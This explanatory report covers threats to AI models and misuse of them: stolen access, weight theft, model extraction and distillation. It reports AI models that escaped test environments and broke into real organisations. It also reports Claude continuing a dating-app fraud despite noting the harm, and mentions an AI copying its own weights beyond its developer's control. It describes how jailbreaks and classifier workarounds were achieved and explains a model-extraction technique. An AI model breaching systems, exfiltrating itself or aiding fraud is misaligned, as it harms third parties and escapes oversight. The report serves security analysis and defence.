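People can also use stolen access to reach a model that isn't for sale. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws, and offered it only to selected organisations for defensive work. Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) says that a handful of people in a private online forum got access the same day and had used the model regularly since.

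One member of the group that gained unauthorized access to Anthropic's Mythos model either worked for an Anthropic contractor or was a contractor; the accounts are unclear on which. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the group combined this person's access with information from a data breach at Mercor, an AI training company, and guessed where the model was located online. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* adds that they used it for harmless tasks such as building simple websites, and that they reportedly had access to other unreleased Anthropic models. According to ETV Bharat's *Mythos Compromised?* (2026), they avoided cybersecurity work to reduce the risk of detection.

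These articles all rely on one Bloomberg report, though Bloomberg saw screenshots and a live demonstration. Anthropic said it was investigating possible access through a supplier's systems and had no evidence that the access went further. Nothing in the accounts suggests that the group copied the weights, so Anthropic could still cut off their access.

Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes David Lindner, the security chief of Contrast Security, who concluded that if a chat group could breach the model, China must already have done so. Lindner offers no evidence for this guess. He argues more persuasively that about 40 companies had access, which probably meant thousands of people, and that each of them was another possible way in.

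### Intrusions by AI models

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face without a criminal directing them. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Hamit, 2026) summarises OpenAI's disclosure that the models used a previously unknown flaw to reach the internet during a cybersecurity test, then got into Hugging Face's production systems.

The disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its test runs. In six of them, Claude models had entered the systems of three real organisations after a configuration error left the test connected to the internet. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. The models' methods included guessing weak passwords and using services that had no login. Two of the organisations hadn't noticed until Anthropic contacted them.

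Sabah's *Yapay zeka devi Anthropic, başka bir yapay zeka tarafından hacklendi!* (2026) reports that someone later broke into Anthropic's own systems, getting in through outside business software in October. The title attributes the attack to another AI. Anthropic confirmed the intrusion but said it was limited to areas such as sales, personnel and IT, and did not reach users' messages, source code or model weights.

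### Which defences work

Most of the useful defences are older than language models. A company can keep keys out of published code, give each key only the permissions it needs, and replace keys regularly, which security staff call rotation. A stolen key that expires after a day is useless to someone who buys it on a marketplace a week later. Rotation won't help for long if the thief is still on the server where the company stores its keys, as could have happened in Sysdig's first case, so the company also has to fix the flaw that let the thief in.

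The most important step in protecting an exposed server is to require a login. Cohen and Fogel say this eliminates opportunistic attacks by resellers, who have plenty of easier targets. Ollama has no built-in login, so Clark recommends keeping it off the public internet and putting any remote access behind a separate server that checks who is connecting. The owner of a public chatbot can't require a password from every visitor but can limit how many requests each visitor makes.

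Spending limits and usage alerts reduce the loss when someone gets in anyway. At the rate in Sysdig's worst case, $1,920 an hour, a firm cap of $500 a day would stop the thief in about 16 minutes. It would also cut off the company's own use until somebody raised the cap. An alert leaves the service running but only helps if someone acts on it. Morin advises companies to have security staff as well as accountants look at unexpected AI costs. Neither measure catches a thief who stays within the company's normal range of use. The owner of a home server has no provider's bill to check and would have to notice a busier processor or a higher electricity bill.

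Amazon requires customers to request access to a model before using it. Sysdig warns against relying on this as a defence, because thieves with enough permissions can make the request themselves.

The model's safeguards can't replace any of these measures, because they screen the content of requests, not whether the user is authorized. The Russian student's project and nearly all harmless role-playing would have been acceptable from a paying customer. Even if a model refused every dangerous request, the provider could still bill the account holder for an intruder's other requests. The Mythos group chose to build simple websites partly because that work was unlikely to attract attention, and there was no reason for Anthropic's filters to block it.

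## Stealing model weights

The people who reached Claude Mythos Preview without permission could use it only while they had access to Anthropic's servers. If they had copied its weights, they would have had a private copy outside the company's filters and logs, and Anthropic could not have disabled it the way the owner of a leaked API key can cancel the key. A thief could also remove the trained refusals, as people do with open-weight models.

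A thief also skips the most expensive part of building a model. In 80,000 Hours' *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo, a security researcher at the American research organisation RAND, cites estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a language model usually cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. At half a cent, a thief could generate about 15.6 trillion tokens with a stolen GPT-4 for the estimated cost of training it.

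*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), which Nevo also led, lists only two things a thief needs besides the weights: computing power to run the model and the model's architecture, the plan of its layers and connections. The architecture is harder to protect than the weights because many employees need to know it and an engineer can memorize it. A thief may also be able to work it out from the weights.

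### Thirty-eight methods in nine categories

The RAND researchers interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at leading AI companies, and compiled a list of 38 methods, or "attack vectors", that could help someone steal weights. They sorted these into nine categories:

- running unauthorised code, usually through a flaw in the target's software
- compromising existing credentials, such as passwords and encryption keys
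- undermining the access control system itself, for example through a hidden weakness in its encryption
- bypassing the main security system altogether, for example by finding a less protected copy
- attacks specific to AI, such as exploiting flaws in machine learning software
- nontrivial access to data or networks, such as wiretaps or reading the signals that equipment gives off
- unauthorised physical access, from planting a small device to an armed break-in
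- supply chain attacks, which go through a supplier or through software the company uses
- human intelligence, including bribery, extortion and getting an agent hired

Most of the methods are familiar from attacks on ordinary computer systems. The intruder who broke into LastPass, a company that stores people's passwords, began with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer. A patch had been available for more than two years. The intruder then installed a program that recorded the employee's keystrokes, and used the captured password to reach sensitive company material. Real operations often combine several categories of attack, as this one did with the first two. In 2022 someone got into the ride-hailing company Uber by deceiving staff into giving up a password and then approving the second login check, without exploiting any software flaw.

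States have more elaborate methods. The CIA and German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a maker of encryption machines, and weakened the encryption in its devices. The two agencies could read a customer's encrypted messages even if the customer followed every security rule. RAND classifies this case as undermining the access control system.

None of these three cases involved model weights. RAND's researchers listed a method if they found a real attack that used it, if most of the experts who commented thought it likely, or if several experts testified to cases that remain secret. The list is therefore good evidence that attackers can get into organisations that take security seriously, but it doesn't show how often anyone has tried to steal a model. The experts were least sure about the methods specific to AI. Two of these, model extraction and distillation, use a model's answers and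 don't require access to the weights file, so the list covers more than ordinary theft.

Defending against one method also does little to stop the others. A company that patches every server promptly can still lose its weights to an employee who takes a bribe, and spending more on software security won't make up for that.

### Five classes of attacker and five security levels

A company cannot defend itself as well against a foreign intelligence service as against an amateur hacker, so RAND defined five classes of attacker by the people, time and money behind a single operation. It then defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to withstand the corresponding class. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), uses the same classes, with budgets from $1,000 to $1 billion.

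| Level | Attackers it is meant to withstand | Rough size of one operation | Examples of what the level adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with some training, several days, up to $1,000 | A second login check; staff get only the access their work requires |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights only on servers, never on laptops; outside security reviews |
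| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; an insider has less money but better access | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying harder; two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million | Hardware limits on outgoing data; four independent layers |
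| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion | Weights on a completely isolated network, except those in production use; eight independent layers |

Each level includes everything in the levels below it. SL2 is mostly ordinary good practice applied without gaps, but it doesn't protect against insiders, whom RAND considers one of the biggest risks at that level. At SL3, RAND groups disgruntled employees with criminal gangs because defending against either costs about the same, although the measures only partly overlap.

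Whether SL4 is enough depends on how badly a state wants the model. The leading states can each mount more than a hundred standard operations a year, but they give only a handful of operations the resources that SL5 is meant to withstand. SL4 might protect a company whose model is one attractive target among many, but it would probably fail if a government considered the model decisive for its security.

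RAND says a system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely" stop its class of attacker, but defines SL5 more cautiously, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to do so. In 2024 its researchers judged that nobody could yet reach SL5, and that standard products could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. They expected companies to need help from national security agencies.

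The experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require and disagreed more at each higher level. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder the most capable states. They also disagreed about how many employees should have access to the weights. Some wanted to limit access to the low tens, while others considered such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. The levels therefore summarize informed opinion, and nobody has published a test of the upper ones against an attack by a state.

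The experts agreed on the value of confidential computing, in which hardware protects data even while a program is using it. Ordinary encryption protects weights in storage and in transit, but a server normally has to decrypt them to run the model, and an intruder on that server can then read them. RAND considered confidential computing a major improvement but not ready for everyday use in mid-2024.

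### Copying two terabytes

A leading model's weights are easier to guard than a password because the file is so large that sending it can take hours or days. A model with one trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. Sending that file takes about 4.4 hours over a connection that carries 1 gigabit (one billion bits) a second, and about 18.5 days at 10 megabits a second.

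A thief could copy the weights overnight with the faster connection, but would need more than two weeks with the slower one, which gives the company more time to notice. A limit on outgoing traffic doesn't have to interfere much with a text service. English text takes up roughly four bytes per token, so 10 megabits a second is enough for about 300,000 tokens a second. The limit would interfere far more with a service that generates video, or with researchers who need to move whole models between data centres.

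A thief can shorten the transfer. Reducing the weights to one byte each, with some loss of quality, halves it to a little over nine days. Someone who controls ten servers, each with its own 10-megabit allowance, could send the original file in less than two days. The limit therefore has to cover all traffic leaving the area where the weights are stored, and somebody has to monitor that traffic. A limit also doesn't stop a person from walking out with a storage drive, so SL4 bans unauthorised devices too.

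The experts whom RAND consulted argued heatedly about these limits. Some thought they would be extremely useful and wouldn't seriously restrict legitimate use. Others thought they would be ineffective and would severely harm legitimate use. Both sides may be right about different systems, since the limit interferes least with legitimate use when a system only needs to send out text. SL4 requires the hardware to enforce the limit, because an intruder who has taken over a server may be able to change a limit set in software.

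RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes an SL5 facility for running finished models. The design splits the system into separate parts and uses "data diodes", devices that let data travel in only one direction. Its operators would have to accept limited connectivity and software they could not freely change. Those restrictions would be hard to work under in a research laboratory, where people alter models and programs every day.

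### Leaks and thefts on the public record

In 2024 RAND knew of at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. It cited press reports about Meta's LLaMA and a model from the French company Mistral.

Meta announced LLaMA in February 2023 and gave the weights to researchers who applied for access, on terms that barred them from sharing the files. About a week later, the weights were available on a public message board through BitTorrent, which lets users download pieces of a file from one another. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications and information agency, describes BitTorrent as designed to evade control by any one party. Meta could ask websites to remove links, but there was no central server to shut down. Mistral later used BitTorrent to publish its Mixtral 8x7B model deliberately.

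Meta had already given the LLaMA weights to approved recipients, so no one had to break in to get them. Whoever leaked the weights had permission to hold them but not to share them, so the leak began as a breach of Meta's terms. The practical result was the same as in a theft, because people without Meta's permission ended up with permanent copies. Under the definition used by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, the leak was theft, because an insider who gives material to an unauthorised person is acting without authorisation, even if the insider's own access was legitimate.

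Better passwords or faster patching at Meta would not have prevented the leak. Meta could have let researchers query the model without giving them the file, much as SL3 would let a company's own staff use weights without copying them. But the researchers could not then have done much of what they wanted the weights for, such as studying the model's internal workings and retraining it. Mistral had a similar leak, which its chief executive confirmed in January 2024 and attributed to an employee of a customer with early access.

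These leaks differ from an intruder copying a closed model from its developer's servers. Alper reported for Reuters in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA* that few cases of malicious actors stealing weights have come to light. By contrast, OpenAI and Anthropic have reported many cases of Chinese companies training their own models on the outputs of American ones.

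Alper was reporting on letters dated 30 September 2026 from Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House of Representatives' select committee on China, to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. Khanna asked for details of each company's defences and data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to get illegal access to its model weights. He warned that China could wipe out the American lead in AI by stealing an advanced model, and that theft by a hostile group outside any government could endanger humanity. None of the companies immediately answered Reuters' request for comment.

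Khanna's questions resembled earlier ones from the Office of Senator Banks (2026), which on 30 April published letters about Chinese espionage to nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The office asked how the companies manage insider threats, whether they can prevent Chinese actors from stealing their models, and whether they have a policy of telling the government about threats they detect.

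A useful answer would identify the class of attacker that a company believes it can stop and who has checked this. By 2024 several developers had published voluntary policies that called for stronger security as models became more dangerous, often defining a security level by the attackers it should withstand. RAND found that the policies did not yet include concrete plans for the security measures. Many of its experts understood that companies had already adopted many of the lower-level measures. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues wrote of their own scheme in 2026 that most leading developers might already be following its lower levels. Both are general impressions rather than audits of particular companies. Anthropic has said that the October intruder did not reach its weights, but this assurance covers only one intrusion and doesn't show which security level protected the weights.

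The small number of public cases is weak evidence that theft is rare. A thief who copies a file leaves the original in place, and a state that has stolen a model has good reason to use it quietly. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of major state attacks they knew of had never become public. Outsiders can't check that claim, and it covers state hacking in general, not just thefts of weights. Still, it means Khanna's request for the companies' own records could produce evidence that press reports cannot.

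Developers may be able to recognise a stolen model if the thief offers it to the public. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, suggests training a model to respond in a particular way to a secret phrase. The developer could then type the phrase into a suspicious service and check for that response. This wouldn't detect a copy that an intelligence agency keeps on its own computers.

### Stealing the methods instead

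An attacker can also steal knowledge of how to build better models. RAND's July 2026 report calls this "algorithmic insights", meaning techniques and design know-how that make AI systems more capable or cheaper to run. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of a model's answers to help train it to give better ones. Someone who stole this method before it was published would not have had a finished model, but could have used the method to improve every language model they trained afterwards.

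Such methods account for much of the progress in AI. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed to train a language model to a given standard fell by half about every eight months. A thief with the right methods could therefore make up for having fewer chips. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point to DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose models competed with leading American ones on several tests and were reportedly trained with about a tenth of the computing power. They attribute this at least partly to better methods, but do not claim that DeepSeek stole them.

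The large size of a weights file makes it harder to steal, but techniques don't have that protection. The central idea behind the transformer, the design that modern language models use, is short enough for someone to learn by overhearing a phone call. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 attack vectors for stealing techniques, in the same nine categories that RAND used for weights. Six are new, including getting a researcher to talk, learning from former employees, and shoulder surfing, which means reading someone's screen from behind them. A glimpse of a screen may be enough to learn a technique, though it is of little use for copying two terabytes of weights.

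The main defence is compartmentalisation, in which each employee knows only the parts of the work they need. At the upper levels this hinders research, because AI researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different teams. The strictest level forbids remote work on protected methods, restricts travel and may require employees to live on site. The 20 experts who took part agreed that compartmentalisation and the risk from insiders were important. They disagreed over whether the strictest measures were worth the disruption, and over some physical defences. Former intelligence staff tended to consider defences such as soundproofing essential, while some cybersecurity specialists doubted them.

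A company can protect its weights more strongly than its methods, or the reverse. Anyone able to run stolen weights can use them immediately, but using stolen methods requires the chips, data and engineers to train a model. A criminal group would therefore probably prefer the weights. A government with its own AI industry might gain more from the methods, which it could apply to successive generations of models.

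### What stolen weights are worth

A stolen model is useful to a thief only to the extent that it is better than the best open-weight one. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that American companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they perform near the frontier, cost little and can be freely customised. If the best open-weight models are only slightly worse than a closed model, a state might reasonably decide that stealing the closed one isn't worth a long and risky operation.

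Banerjee makes this argument in a short essay that he describes as hastily written. He guesses that other countries might pay more than $100 million for a stolen model, but doubts that it would be worth much to them if open-weight models were only a couple of months behind. He also doubts that a thief could make money by selling public access, because the original developer has more chips and lower costs and could respond by releasing its best model. A rival would also learn little from the weights, which reveal a model's architecture but not much about how the developer trained it. But Banerjee adds that anyone able to steal the weights has probably stolen many of the methods too.

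Open-weight models can be close to a closed model on average but far behind it in one dangerous skill. An attacker who wanted Claude Mythos Preview for its skill at finding security flaws would still have reason to steal its weights, even if an open-weight model wrote equally good essays. The attacker would have an advantage until a freely available model matched that skill, which might be long enough to find and exploit many flaws.

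The comparison also leaves out unreleased models. A developer may use a new model internally for months, and the lag between released models doesn't measure how far ahead it is. Banerjee considers this the case where theft could matter most. He gives the hypothetical example of an internal model that makes AI research five times faster. A country that stole it could speed up its own research by the same factor and overtake its rivals.

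A thief would need enough chips to get that benefit. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* reports that OpenAI planned to run its automated research "intern" with around eight times as much effective computing power as DeepSeek has in total. A company in DeepSeek's position could steal such a model but run far fewer copies of it than OpenAI could, so its research would speed up by much less than five times.

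The shortage of chips also gives thieves a stronger reason to steal weights. According to Transformer, DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that he needed 200,000 of Huawei's chips to train a leading model and that Huawei could supply only 16,000. Someone who steals finished weights doesn't have to do that training. Even if 16,000 chips could not support a public service with millions of users, they might be enough to run the model for an intelligence agency or a group of weapons researchers. Banerjee's doubts about selling access to the public don't apply to those buyers.

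Some thieves wouldn't care about the market. Banerjee mentions activists who might publish a stolen model on principle, though he thinks this very unlikely. He also mentions an AI model that copies its own weights to a computer outside its developer's control. A state would have good reason not to publish a stolen model, because publishing it would reveal the theft and lead companies to tighten their security before the state could try again.

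RAND excludes models that are already public from its framework because guarding a particular copy no longer has any value. Guarding a closed model also becomes less valuable as freely available models catch up with it. Its weights are therefore likely to be worth most to a thief during training and internal use, before customers have access to the model. A company that waits until the public launch to strengthen its security would leave the weights exposed during this period.

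## Breaking the rules from a valid account

A customer can abuse a hosted model from their own account, without stealing a password or a file, by asking for forbidden help or using the model's answers to train a competing model. The provider gave them access, so the rule they break is its use policy. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to anyone who submits inputs to the company's products, including people who reach Claude through a cloud company, an authorised reseller or another firm's app.

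Many of these accounts are valid only in a loose sense, because their users got permission by deception. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and many of the users it has accused hid their location or signed up under false names. Some of the networks that open such accounts also use stolen API keys, which counts as breaking in.

### What a forbidden request gains

A successful jailbreak gets the user an answer the model would otherwise have refused to give. It doesn't give them the model's weights, other customers' data or control of the provider's servers.

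Some forbidden uses don't need a jailbreak, because every request looks ordinary. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a Chinese app studio that used Claude to play the members of more than 20 dating apps, which the studio advertised as fully human. Over two weeks in April, more than 4,700 invented personas exchanged messages with at least 25,000 real people, who had to pay to keep talking once they used up their allowance. The studio's instructions to Claude read like those of an ordinary role-playing service, so the fraud wasn't visible within any one conversation. In a few of the exchanges Anthropic sampled, Claude mentioned the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character in its replies.

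A filter that checks one exchange at a time is unlikely to catch a fraud like this. If the provider notices the pattern in its logs, it can ban the accounts, warn the victims, tell other AI companies and refer the case to the authorities.

### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

Anthropic took most of these steps after it noticed suspicious activity in mid-September 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the activity as a spying operation and attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company calls GTG-1002. GTG stands for "Generative Threat Group", Anthropic's label for people it catches abusing AI.

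According to the law firm Paul, Weiss's summary of the findings, the group tried to get into about 30 organisations around the world, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Claude carried out 80–90% of the operation independently. The group got past Claude's safeguards by lying about who they were and what the work was for.

In this campaign, the group misused Claude, which Anthropic permitted it to access, to try to break into organisations that had given it no permission. Anthropic could act directly against the misuse. According to The National CIO Review's *Claude at the Center of the First Documented AI-Driven Cyberattack*, Anthropic banned the accounts, notified the affected organisations, and shared its findings with government agencies and industry partners. It also added classifiers to recognise similar activity.

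The 80–90% figure is Anthropic's own estimate, and outsiders don't have the logs needed to check it. It also doesn't account for how difficult each task was. If a model runs thousands of routine scans while a person chooses the targets and decides which stolen files matter, the model has done most of the work, but the attack may still have depended on the person.

By September 2026, Anthropic was reporting that this way of working had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to people working alone. Publicly available software now reproduces much of the 2025 group's setup. One Russian-speaking operator, whom Anthropic links to a known espionage group, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable and new, so they don't show how common such attacks are.

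The 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026 are a broader sample. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) reports that 67.3% of them had used AI to make malware or other attack tools. The sample includes only people Anthropic caught, and those who hid better may have behaved differently.

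### Biology research from disguised accounts

Misuse is harder to recognise when the same work could produce either a vaccine or a weapon. Anthropic's September report describes five cases of scientists using Claude for biological research of this kind. All of the scientists had bypassed Anthropic's regional restrictions, and Anthropic banned their accounts. It withheld the names of the scientists and their institutions, and it does not claim that any of them intended harm.

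The first case began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants proposed to alter the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus in ways that could help it spread and evade the immune system. They planned to do the work at a military research institute, which made Anthropic more suspicious. Its investigators found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. The platform disguised where the requests came from and sent them through a service that keeps no record of their content.

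Anthropic banned the associated accounts and alerted governments and other AI companies. The operator was back within days. Its developers also changed the platform to use other companies' more permissive models for biology requests that Claude would normally refuse.

In the second case, on bird flu, the classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models limited the researcher to its weakest ones, which Anthropic judged to have given little help, most of it clerical. But in the third case Claude Opus 5, a much stronger model, took about an hour to draft a complete grant application for research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. The classifiers allowed this because the applicants proposed to weaken a virus, although the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one. The last two cases, on venoms and toxins, also went ahead largely unhindered. Anthropic had designed its classifier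 to keep novices from making known weapons of catastrophic power, and these researchers were experts working on new compounds.

The headline of McPhillips's CNN report, *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, is therefore stronger than the evidence supports. The classifiers let most of the work through in three of the five cases, and nobody has shown that any of it was meant for a weapon. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

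Anthropic banned the venom and toxin researchers for breaking its regional rules, not for what they were studying. A scientist in a country where Claude is available could have asked the same questions and kept the account. Anthropic concludes that it can safely offer its strongest biological capabilities only to users whose identity and institution it has checked. Those checks would confirm who is asking, but an approved scientist could still misuse the answers.

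### Bans and appeals

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, nearly eight times the 1.45 million it reported for the previous half-year. Dangerous use didn't necessarily rise eightfold, because the totals cover every kind of violation, including use from an unsupported country, and a single reseller can open thousands of accounts.

Anthropic also bans people who have done nothing wrong. In the first half of 2026, 398,000 users appealed and 42,000 won, or more than one in ten. In the previous half-year, 1,700 out of 52,000 won, about one in thirty. Some customers banned by mistake presumably never appealed, so the true number of errors is unknown.

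### Working out a model's size from its answers

Some account holders use a model's answers to infer its parameters or structure, which is called model extraction. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) presented the first such attack to recover exact information about the internals of commercial language models. OpenAI gave the researchers permission to try it on five of its models.

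The method exploits the last step in a model's calculation. By then, the model has reduced the prompt to a list of numbers called the hidden layer. The final layer of weights turns this list into a score for every token in the model's vocabulary, and a higher score makes a token more likely to come next. The list is much shorter than the vocabulary. In the largest version of the original LLaMA, for example, it had 8,192 numbers, while the vocabulary had 32,000 tokens. The 32,000 scores therefore can't vary independently.

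A toy model with two hidden units, *a* and *b*, and a five-word vocabulary shows how this reveals the size of the hidden layer.

| Word | How the model computes its score | Prompt 1 (*a* = 2, *b* = 1) | Prompt 2 (*a* = 1, *b* = 3) | Prompt 3 (*a* = 4, *b* = 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tea | *a* | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| milk | *b* | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| soup | *a* + *b* | 3 | 4 | 11 |
| rice | *a* − *b* | 1 | −2 | −3 |
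| bread | 2*a* + *b* | 5 | 5 | 15 |

Suppose an attacker can see the scores but not *a*, *b* or the formulas. The third list of scores equals the first plus twice the second (for soup, 3 + 2 × 4 = 11). The attacker could have found the multipliers, 1 and 2, from tea and milk alone and then predicted the other three scores. Every later list will also be a combination of the first two, because two numbers determine all five scores. If the model had three hidden units, the third list would normally not be a combination of the first two, but the fourth would be a combination of the first three. The attacker can therefore find the number of hidden units by counting the lists that are not combinations of earlier ones.

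In general, let *h* be the number of hidden units and *l* the number of tokens. The final layer is a table of weights **W** with *l* rows and *h* columns, and the scores for a prompt are **W** multiplied by the prompt's *h* hidden numbers. If the attacker puts the answers to *n* prompts side by side in a table **Q**, and **H** is the table of the corresponding hidden numbers, then **Q** = **WH**. The rank of a table is the size of the largest set of its columns in which no column is a mixture (a sum of multiples) of the others. The table of the three answers in the toy model has rank 2. Every column of **Q** is a mixture of the *h* columns of **W**, so the rank of **Q** can't be greater than *h*. It equals *h* if **W** and **H** both have rank *h*, which is almost always true once the attacker has collected at least *h* varied answers.

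Real models round their numbers, so no answer is an exact combination of earlier ones. Carlini and colleagues therefore measured how strongly the answers varied in each independent direction and looked for a sudden drop. With Pythia 1.4B, an open model with 2,048 hidden units, they needed slightly more than 2,048 answers to see the drop. They tested the method on six open models and found the size to within one unit for five of them. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, they found 757 units instead of the 768 in its design, because the model uses only 757 directions at its normal precision.

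The same answers also reveal most of the information about the final layer's weights, but never their exact values. In the toy model, the developer could double *a* and halve every weight that multiplies it, and all the scores would stay the same, so no number of questions could distinguish the two versions. Carlini and colleagues proved a similar result for real language models.

Commercial services didn't show customers all the scores. OpenAI's programming interface gave customers the probabilities of the five most likely tokens and let them raise or lower the scores of tokens they chose. The researchers could combine these features to reconstruct the full list of scores a few tokens at a time. This took many queries, but each cost little.

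| Model | Cost of finding the hidden layer's size | Cost of extracting the whole final layer |
|---|---|---|
| ada (1,024 hidden units) | $1 | $4 |
| babbage (2,048 hidden units) | $2 | $12 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, November 2023 version | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that the sizes were right and asked the researchers not to publish those of the GPT-3.5 models. The researchers didn't extract the final layers of those models either. But Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta discovered the same weakness at about the same time. In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024), they published an estimate of about 4,096 hidden units for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which cost less than $1,000 to produce.

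The final layer is a small part of a model. In the largest original LLaMA, it would contain 8,192 × 32,000 weights, or about 262 million of the model's 65 billion (0.4%). In a blog post also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), the researchers say the method probably can't be extended to the rest of the model. The earlier layers include steps that are not simple multiplication and addition, and even one such step breaks the pattern in the toy model.

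The researchers told the affected providers in December 2023. Google changed its service after the usual 90 days, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Both limited customers' ability to get probabilities and adjust scores in the same query. The attack is still possible, but about ten times as expensive. Anthropic had never let customers adjust the scores, so the attack didn't work on its models. The weakness came from one convenient feature, and a provider could fix most of it without retraining its models.

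### Copying behaviour instead of weights

Distillation can work from ordinary answers, without probabilities or scores. The developer of a new model (the student) sends many questions to a stronger model (the teacher), then adjusts the student's weights to make it more likely to produce the teacher's answers. The developer can also have the teacher write practice tasks or grade the student's attempts. Answers that show the teacher's reasoning are especially valuable, because the student can also learn how to work through a problem.

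A student can behave much like its teacher yet have entirely different weights, because it starts from its own weights and may have a different number of layers. As the toy model shows, many sets of weights can produce the same answers, and training stops at whichever suitable set it reaches. A student with three hidden units could match all fifteen scores in the table. A student may also fail to match its teacher on questions outside the collected set. Carlini and colleagues distinguish attacks that aim for fidelity, meaning the same output on every input, from attacks that aim for accuracy, meaning equally good performance in some area. Companies that distil a rival's programming skill want accuracy, so they don't care whether their model copies the rival's mistakes.

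This difference also affects safeguards. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) warns that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the teacher's protections. ASIS International reports that a White House memorandum makes a similar claim. The claim is plausible, since a collection of answers about programming would contain few refusals to help with weapons. But the student's developer can train refusals separately, and Anthropic gives no test results comparing the students with Claude. In its September report, Anthropic adds that distillation can pass on dangerous biological or cyber skills even when the answers barely mention those subjects. It attributes this finding to its own research but gives no figures.

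Many developers distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, and Anthropic calls this legitimate. It uses "illicit distillation" to mean a covert, industrial-scale campaign to reproduce another company's capabilities without authorisation. A student who openly trained a small model on a few hundred of Claude's answers might break the terms of service but would not fit that definition.

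### The campaigns Anthropic reported

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of running such campaigns. It counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax was responsible for about four-fifths of the exchanges and DeepSeek for less than 1%. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

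The next accusation concerned Alibaba, a much larger company. Anthropic told Senators Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren in a letter on 10 June that people linked to Qwen, Alibaba's AI laboratory, had conducted more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June, using almost 25,000 accounts, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude* reports that Bloomberg saw a copy of the letter. This campaign was larger than the three earlier ones combined.

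The accounts averaged about 1,150 exchanges each over 45 days, or 26 a day. A programmer who relies on Claude at work could easily send that many. An account with this average wouldn't stand out by volume, although some accounts were probably much busier than others. Anthropic says it recognized the campaigns it described in February by patterns across accounts, such as nearly identical prompts, shared payment methods and coordinated timing.

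Anthropic's September report gives higher counts and names more companies. The figures for Alibaba in the last two columns cover overlapping periods, so they can't be added together.

| Company | February 2026 disclosure | June 2026 letter | September 2026 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 28.8 million | Over 151 million, May–July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | – | Over 23 million, May–July |
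| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | – | Over 12.1 million, 14 days in July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | – | No count |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | – | – | Over 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | – | – | Over 400,000, 20 days in March and April |
| SenseTime | – | – | No count |

At its peak, Alibaba's campaign produced nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. That is roughly 850 per account, which is much harder to mistake for one person's work. When Anthropic banned one pool of accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool that other companies were also using.

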